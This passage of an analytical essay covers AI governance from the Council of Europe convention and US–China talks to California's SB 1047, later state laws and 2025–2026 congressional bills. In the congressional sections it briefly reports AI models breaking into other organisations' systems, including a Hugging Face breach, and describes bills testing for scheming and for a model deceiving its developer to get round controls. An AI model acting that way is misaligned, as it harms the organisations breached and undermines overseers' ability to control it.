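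Enforcement is also light. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can interpret the convention and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. Commentators quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* criticised the lack of enforcement and the loopholes as soon as Britain, the United States and the EU had signed.

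More than two years later, the convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU already had the AI Act, so ratifying required very little more of it.

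Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026) discusses why the others are waiting. Ratification can require a vote in parliament and new domestic rules. Entry into force would also start the work of the conference, which might gradually make vague duties more definite. Meanwhile, signatories can already say that they support the world's first binding AI treaty. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A signature does have some legal effect, because the law of treaties forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's purpose before it ratifies.

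The only binding AI treaty doesn't yet bind anyone. China, India and Russia had no part in negotiating it, and GPPi (2026) considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump, so it probably won't apply to the United States or China, where most frontier models come from.

### Did the summits take the place of a treaty?

This suspicion has some merit. Summits take up a lot of time that leaders and officials could spend on other negotiations, and they let a government appear to act. Sunak hosted the world's first summit on AI's dangers while declining to rush into regulation. The Seoul summit came within three weeks of the date Miotti and Wasil had wanted for considering a treaty, but governments collected promises from companies instead.

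But a summit can only displace a treaty that governments might otherwise have made, and there are several reasons to doubt they would have made this one.

The most obvious obstacle to a binding agreement was the American constitution, which requires two-thirds of the senators present, normally 67, to consent to a treaty. Democrats would have needed 16 Republican votes, compared with nine for a licensing bill. Biden could have made an executive agreement without the Senate, but Trump could then have dropped it as easily as he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

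Treaties are also slow to negotiate. The Council of Europe's negotiators took two years over a fairly undemanding text, without China at the table. If governments had begun negotiating at Bletchley and moved at the same pace, they would have finished in late 2025, with Trump in the White House. Governments can move faster when they're frightened enough, but in 2023 there had been no AI disaster to frighten them.

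China's position is harder to judge. Defenders of the summits say that China came to Bletchley because the terms were weak, and that a demand for inspections would have kept it away. That's plausible, since China signed the vague texts at Bletchley and Paris but didn't sign the ministers' more specific one in Seoul. But three decisions are thin evidence, and China may have had other reasons for not signing in Seoul. Nobody tested whether it would have accepted stricter terms in exchange for American limits.

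The refusals in Paris show that a binding agreement was out of reach by 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2023, when the Biden administration was willing to lead on international AI agreements. It later sponsored the first major UN resolution on AI, which all 193 member states supported, though it too was non-binding.

The chance that better advocacy would have produced a binding treaty between the United States and China by the end of 2024 was probably well under 1%. This is even stronger evidence against the charge's second premise than Congress's record is.

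A more modest request, that governments commit to negotiating by a deadline, might have worked. At a climate conference in Berlin in 1995, governments set a deadline for agreeing on binding emissions limits without saying what the limits would be, and they adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. A similar commitment in the Bletchley Declaration wouldn't have required any country to stop anything, and it would have given later summits an agenda that a host couldn't quietly replace. But agreeing to negotiate doesn't ensure that a country will join the resulting treaty. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate deal that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

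### The US–China channel

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have made slightly more progress in direct talks. Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The two presidents later agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The talks didn't continue when Trump returned to office.

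Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In July, officials were planning a September meeting, which would be the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI".

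The outlet's headline compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, so a hotline doesn't have to replace a treaty. But they had already been negotiating a test ban for five years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would be a useful step towards any later agreement, because two countries can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities unless they measure those capabilities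 in similar ways.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither account mentions a signed text or a definition of which incidents one side must report to the other. It's unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the promised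 November exchange.

That week, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks Beijing can see that Trump's officials are fighting among themselves and doesn't know whom to talk to.

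## California's SB 1047 and the state laws after its veto

California came much closer than Congress to enacting a strong law on frontier AI. Its legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in August 2024, and the bill failed only because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By then safety advocates had a finished text, a committed legislator and a broad group of supporters, all of which they had lacked in Washington in 2023.

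### From SB 294 to SB 1047

Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, announced SB 294, a forerunner of SB 1047, on 13 September 2023. It was an intent bill, which describes what a legislator hopes to do and can't advance until someone adds the full text. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, developers would have had to "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they would respond to signs of danger. A reviewing body would have assessed their plans. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model.

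Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, praised the bill in the announcement. Christiano said that by requiring scaling policies, California could hold companies accountable without meaningfully slowing innovation. Anthropic published its own scaling policy six days later. Christiano was one of the main designers of scaling policies, and his support from the start for a law requiring them is good evidence against the suspicion that he preferred promises to legislation.

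Part of the delay that followed was due to California's legislative calendar. Legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so the usual deadline for 2023 had passed before GPT-4 and the pause letter were released. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, early in the next legislative year.

Three outside groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power and worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. An early version of the bill would have made such companies publish their prices and charge customers fairly, but the final version dropped these requirements.

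### How the bill would have worked

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Serious crimes by a model acting with little human supervision also counted if they did as much harm.

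Suppose a company wanted to train a model with $200 million of computing power.

1. Before training, it would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It would publish a redacted copy.
2. Before release, it would assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
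3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it couldn't release the model, or use it for much besides further training and testing.
4. It would report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and submit a statement of compliance every year. From 2026 it would also have to hire an independent auditor annually.
5. If it broke the law and so caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million here. A later violation could cost it up to 30%, or $60 million.

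The third step went further than Biden's executive order, which gave nobody the power to block a release. It was still weaker than a licence, because the company would judge the risk first and would not need anyone's approval. The attorney general could challenge that judgement in court and seek an order against the company.

The shutdown requirement applied only to training and to copies under the developer's control. A company that had published its model's weights wouldn't have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. But it would have had to test for what others could do with the model after modifying it, for example by removing its safeguards, so publishing the weights of a dangerous model could still have broken the law.

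The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' systems.

### The concessions of August 2024

The version that legislators considered in the spring was stricter. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a "positive safety determination" that developers would have had to attempt before training a model. They could make one only if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Otherwise, they would have needed extra safeguards. Developers would have had to submit these determinations to a new Frontier Model Division and certify them under penalty of perjury.

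Wiener made his biggest concessions on 15 August:

- He removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. A nine-member board inside an existing agency took over some of the division's work.
- He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".
- He narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.
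- He exempted researchers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) an open-source model, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

He also strengthened one part of the bill. Because no division remained to receive the safety protocols, the bill now required companies to publish them, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

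The change to "reasonable care" was a loss for safety advocates because the new standard would probably have required less of developers. But developers would have had a clearer idea of what the law required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that courts have hundreds of years of precedents on reasonable care.

Dropping the perjury penalty probably did less damage. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, and the spring version of the bill protected developers who promptly reported honest mistakes, though some critics had claimed that the division could jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

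### Supporters and opponents

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, objecting to the new division and to lawsuits before any harm had occurred. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that he was still uneasy about the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic had obtained many but not all of the changes it wanted (IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*), and gave a fairly weak endorsement in return.

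OpenAI opposed the bill that same week, arguing that it would hurt innovation and that the federal government should set rules on national security. Sam Altman had asked for a federal licensing agency in May 2023, so the company was consistent about who should regulate. But Congress wasn't close to passing anything, and a licence would have restricted OpenAI more than SB 1047 would have.

| Person or group | Position | Main reason |
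|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell | For | Future models could cause a catastrophe |
| At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies | For | The strongest models might soon pose severe risks |
| Elon Musk | For | Governments should regulate AI like other risky products |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Against | Legal liability would hurt start-ups and open-source AI |
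| Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun | Against | Companies would stop releasing open models |
| Representative Zoe Lofgren | Against | Companies might leave California or withhold models there |
| Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group | Against | The rules would entrench the largest developers |
| Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce | Against | A model's size is a poor guide to its risk, and federal agencies were already writing guidelines |

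Lofgren's warning, quoted by CoinGeek, was only partly right. The bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company couldn't have avoided it by moving its headquarters. The complaint about start-ups was also misleading in its simplest form, because hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training one model. The better argument is that many start-ups build on free models such as Meta's Llama and would suffer if Meta stopped publishing them. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, by contrast, thought liability would make open models safer and therefore more popular.

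The supporters also included allies the movement had mostly lacked in 2023. A California ironworkers' council backed the bill in the spring, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women later wrote to Newsom. More than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement. Leicht thought opponents could easily portray allies like SAG-AFTRA as self-interested groups trying to slow AI adoption, although he acknowledged that the bill had sincere supporters across the political spectrum.

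Some of the organised opposition that Leicht blames on the push for early regulation formed very quickly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, attacked SB 1047 within two weeks of its introduction (ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024)), and nine trade associations had opposed it by the first committee hearing in April. These groups existed long before the bill, though it may have brought them together with investors and academics.

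### Votes and polls

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the weaker, amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against than in May. The concessions may have won votes in the Assembly, but they evidently didn't satisfy the bill's opponents.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. SB 1047's 30 votes in the Senate were enough, but it would have needed 54 in the Assembly. California legislators had not overridden a veto in more than forty years, and they didn't try to override this one.

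Both sides commissioned polls, which gave very different results:

| Who paid for the poll | Who answered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | Californians, in three polls from July to late August | About 59%, then 65%, then 70% |
| Center for AI Safety, a sponsor | Californians | 77% |
| Economic Security Project, linked to a sponsor | Registered voters across the country | 78% |
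| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | Californians | 28%, with 46% opposed |

Much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. The sponsors' polls described companies testing for risks such as biological weapons and adding "reasonable safeguards", but left out the objections to the bill. The Chamber's question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, and small start-ups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The Chamber's question was worse, since the bill's cost threshold excluded small start-ups. But the sponsors' polls mainly show that people like the idea of testing dangerous products. Few respondents could have had a firm opinion about SB 1047 itself, so Newsom had little reason to fear that a veto would anger voters.

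### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that it might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill chose which models to regulate by size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI was heading.

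Many people suspected political reasons. Newsom was widely expected to run for president, and many of the bill's opponents were rich or powerful.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Size and cost are poor measures of risk | Newsom gave this reason, and cheap models would have escaped the bill | A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a computing threshold |
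| The evidence was too immature | He gave this reason and asked experts for advice | The bill told a state agency to update the computing threshold every year |
| The bill would hurt California's AI industry | His message mentions that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies are in the state | The bill would have covered only a handful of them |
| Companies and investors persuaded him | They campaigned for a veto, and he repeated one of their arguments | He may simply have found the argument convincing |
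| Senior Democrats persuaded him | Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and eight other California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto it | He may have reached the same view independently |
| He wanted donors for a presidential campaign | He had a motive | A motive alone doesn't show why he acted |

There is fairly good evidence that Newsom listened to the bill's opponents, though it doesn't show that anyone bought the veto. In April, the trade associations told the Senate Judiciary Committee that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than larger ones, and Newsom's main objection in September was nearly identical. He also announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had campaigned against the bill, would help develop new rules.

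Newsom's stated grounds for the veto are also hard to take entirely at face value, because SB 53 has the same supposed defect, a crude threshold. The best defence of him is that such a threshold matters less in a law that mostly requires companies to publish information than in one that can block a release. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

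SB 1047 counts against the complaint that the movement failed mainly because it was unprepared. The bill's supporters had spent months refining the text, and they won clear majorities in both chambers. The veto fits the complaint that the movement lacked political power much better, since the governor could stop the bill alone and its supporters had little to offer him or threaten him with. The veto also came more than a year after attention peaked. The governor might have found the same bill harder to veto in the summer of 2023, when the extinction statement was recent and the opposition hadn't yet organized, but Wiener had no text to send him then.

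### Did the bill understate the danger?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the bill's supporters made a different mistake. In an online discussion of his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he complained that SB 1047 barely alluded to extinction. He would have written a bill that openly addressed that danger, cited the warnings of scientists and company heads, and set rules designed to prevent it. In his view, SB 1047 implied that serious people couldn't talk about extinction and that annual safety reports would do much to solve the problem. He thinks it may also have hardened Newsom, Pelosi, and Republicans such as Cruz and Vance against regulation.

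One participant replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and would have attracted fewer supporters. The companies and investors who had fought the mild version would not have welcomed a harsher one. The participant also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though by far less than needed. They added that the people who worked on the bill were quite willing to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous.

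Soares partly accepted this. He recalled telling people at the time that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. He added that the cautious bill failed anyway, so its caution looks less valuable now than it did then.

He is right about the text. Its findings mention "novel threats to public safety" and weapons of mass destruction, but never extinction. However, legislators heard the stronger warning elsewhere. The Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing discussed "existential risks", quoted the pause letter at length and reproduced the extinction statement in full. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The subject evidently didn't put these senators off, which supports Soares's claim that politicians can tolerate it. But Newsom's objections were about thresholds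 and evidence, and a bill about extinction would have been at least as vulnerable to both.

### The laws that followed

Newsom's experts published their report in June 2025 and recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, and expanded it to match their recommendations. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists a Senate vote of 37 to 0, but that vote took place before Wiener added most of the duties for developers. Anthropic endorsed the expanded version, and Newsom signed it that September.

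New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to the law California had enacted. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

| Law | Main duties | Start | Compared with SB 1047 |
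|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, tests, no release at unreasonable risk, outside audits | January 2025; audits and the main penalties from January 2026 | |
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents | January 2026 | Keeps published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Drops the release ban, shutdown capability, outside audits and checks on cloud customers |
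| RAISE Act, New York | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Keeps published safety plans and the 72-hour deadline. Drops the release ban, shutdown capability and outside audits |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly independent audits | Audits from 2028 | Brings back outside audits |

The penalties also shrank. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is enough to embarrass a large developer, but a company expecting to earn billions from a release could easily afford it.

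### Did company frameworks become law?

In his case for voluntary commitments, Peter Wildeford predicts that legislators will require practices that companies have already tried. The state laws fit that prediction quite well. Wiener said the duties in SB 1047 followed practices "pioneered by leading developers", and ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he presented the bill as codifying commitments that large companies had already made. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have the kind of document that Anthropic first published voluntarily.

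But Wiener proposed compulsory scaling policies before any company had published one, let alone shown that it worked, so the companies didn't go first in the way Wildeford's account suggests. He and the companies had taken the idea from some of the same researchers, who promoted it to both at once. Company practice probably made the later laws easier to pass, because a developer that already had a framework couldn't plausibly call one impossible, but it isn't clear that legislators needed to wait for companies to adopt them.

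The most important part of the scaling policies, the promise to stop, also didn't become law. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar requirement at release. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own risk thresholds and can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and did not prevent the change.

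SB 1047 would also have been better at turning good practice into law. A court could have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by comparing its safety protocol with those of companies with similar models. If Anthropic and Google adopted a stronger safeguard, a competitor without it would have had a weaker defence. SB 53 has no such comparison, so a careful company's framework puts no legal pressure on its competitors.

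Some evidence also supports the critics' rival prediction that officials and companies would use softer measures as a reason to wait. The trade associations complained that SB 1047 went further than any voluntary commitment, and pointed to Biden's executive order and the testing guidelines that federal agencies were writing. Newsom's veto message cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on guidance as an example of a better approach. Within a year the Trump administration had revoked the order and redirected the institute, so these measures proved easier to undo than a statute would have been.

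### How much time the veto cost

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, companies would have had to publish safety protocols from January 2025. SB 53 introduced a similar duty in January 2026, so the veto delayed it by one year. The main penalties under SB 1047 wouldn't have begun until January 2026 anyway. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits from 2026. Illinois will require them from 2028, a delay of roughly two years. In September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing, one of which gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks.

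The loss of the release ban is much more serious because it has no end date. Neither California nor New York now forbids a developer to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, although legislators in both states voted for that rule. The veto is therefore a continuing defeat for anyone who thinks such a ban is the main point of regulation, but a delay of about a year for anyone who mainly wants governments and the public to know what developers are doing.

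In return, safety advocates won laws that the industry found easier to accept. SB 53 provoked much less opposition than SB 1047, and other states have adopted its approach or added to it. That might have happened without the veto, but SB 1047 had already made publishing a safety plan look like the moderate option. It is too early to call this a lasting settlement, because Congress could still override the state laws, and the main duties under New York's and Illinois's laws haven't begun.

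## Congress in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 safety advocates had no frontier AI bill ready for a willing senator, few lobbyists and hardly any allies. By the autumn of 2026 they had a bill, more lobbyists and more allies, and leading AI companies were asking Congress for mandatory rules. Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. The years 2025 and 2026 are therefore a useful, if imperfect, test of what better preparation would have achieved in 2023.

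### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal published their one-page licensing framework in September 2023 and introduced a bill two years later. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over the models' code, training data and weights on request. The department would try to defeat the models' safeguards and look for signs of scheming or loss of control.

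A developer that refused to take part couldn't release its model, even as open source, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. A developer that took part could apparently still release a model that did badly in the tests, because the ban depends only on participation. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. It would also draw up options in case superintelligence seemed likely, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

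The bill is more cautious than the 2023 framework because the government would gather evidence first and Congress would decide about licences later. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor, has warned that testing before release isn't enough and that governments also need reports of what goes wrong in use. The bill has no permanent system for such reports.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its rules for frontier AI resembled California's SB 53 but included much stronger checks. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety plan and disclose its risk assessments before each release. Every six months, licensed auditors with full access to the developer's records, staff and systems would check whether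 it was following the plan (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both the duties and the limits on the states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

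Many of the movement's potential allies disliked this trade. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Artists wanted that rule, and the audits they would have gotten in exchange did nothing for them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected.

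The draft was so broad that, as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

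The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and rules for licensing the organisations that check them, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The minimum requirements are an important advance on SB 53, which lets each company choose its own risk thresholds. Companies would have to report incidents such as stolen weights, loss of control, or, outside a planned test, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

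The commerce secretary's proposed power to suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" would partly restore what California lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It is weaker than a licensing requirement, because a developer could go ahead until the secretary found such a risk. But a company that defied a suspension order could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

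Several people who had criticised the June draft preferred the new bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that wants compulsory audits, praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing rules. The bill still barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

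If federal law required an audit every year and a state later required one every six months, the July bill would block the state's rule, while Trahan's version would allow it. Companies that want one national standard therefore have much less to gain from her version. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

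Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. By 4 December the House hadn't voted on the FRONTIER Act, and its two main authors no longer backed the same text.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked with Ted Cruz to revive a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023. The original bill mainly covered how organisations use AI. The new draft would give frontier developers a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override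 state AI laws.

Cruz had led the Senate campaign for a ban on state AI laws the year before, so his willingness to negotiate a duty of care was a real change. In return, he would have got preemption. The deal looked close on 10 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 16 September, the chance of action before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

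On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to happen in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

Thune controls the Senate's timetable and Cruz chairs the committee responsible for the bill, but they couldn't reach an agreement that enough Democrats would accept. In 2023 advocates could still reasonably have thought that a powerful sponsor would solve most of their problems.

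### A ban and a kill switch

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a new safety agency. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured computer systems.

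The definition could be too broad or too narrow. Existing models already speed up some AI research, and OpenAI's have broken into another company's systems, so if meeting one or two of the criteria were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already use. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could argue that a very dangerous system just missed one. Sanders and Casar have made a much bolder demand than any member of Congress made in 2023, but they have no known Republican partner.

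The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is more modest. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A bill written quickly after a scare can miss what caused the scare, which is a good argument for drafting bills in advance.

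| Proposal | What it would mainly do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory government testing | Introduced in September 2025, not law |
| Great American AI Act | Audits and safety plans, with limits on state laws | Split up; eleven bills cleared a House committee in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Minimum safety standards, audits and emergency suspension | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
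| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | A duty of care and power to block models | Talks stalled in September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A superintelligence ban and a pause | Introduced in both chambers, not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and government shutdown orders | Introduced in July, not law |

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire.

### The growing demand for a law

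By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, about 7% of Congress) had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or the loss of human control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023. The count comes from a tracker kept by AIPN, which lobbies for federal AI policy. Both AIPN and the advocate who publicised the count, who runs a think tank that briefs officials about these dangers, benefit if advocacy appears to work.

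Supporters of this work also say the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months. That can't be true of the whole period, since even one member in early 2023 would have become more than 150 by mid-2026. The rise is plausible, but a member who mentions a danger won't necessarily vote for a law against it. The same advocate thought only about three members were ready to act.

Members had more reason to speak up after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 13 September, Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Three days later, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. The caucus plans to help write bills and respond to incidents.

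OpenAI used almost the same language as the movement's critics. On 9 September its head of global affairs published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned. He wanted common testing requirements, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He thought waiting too long was now a greater risk than passing an imperfect law.

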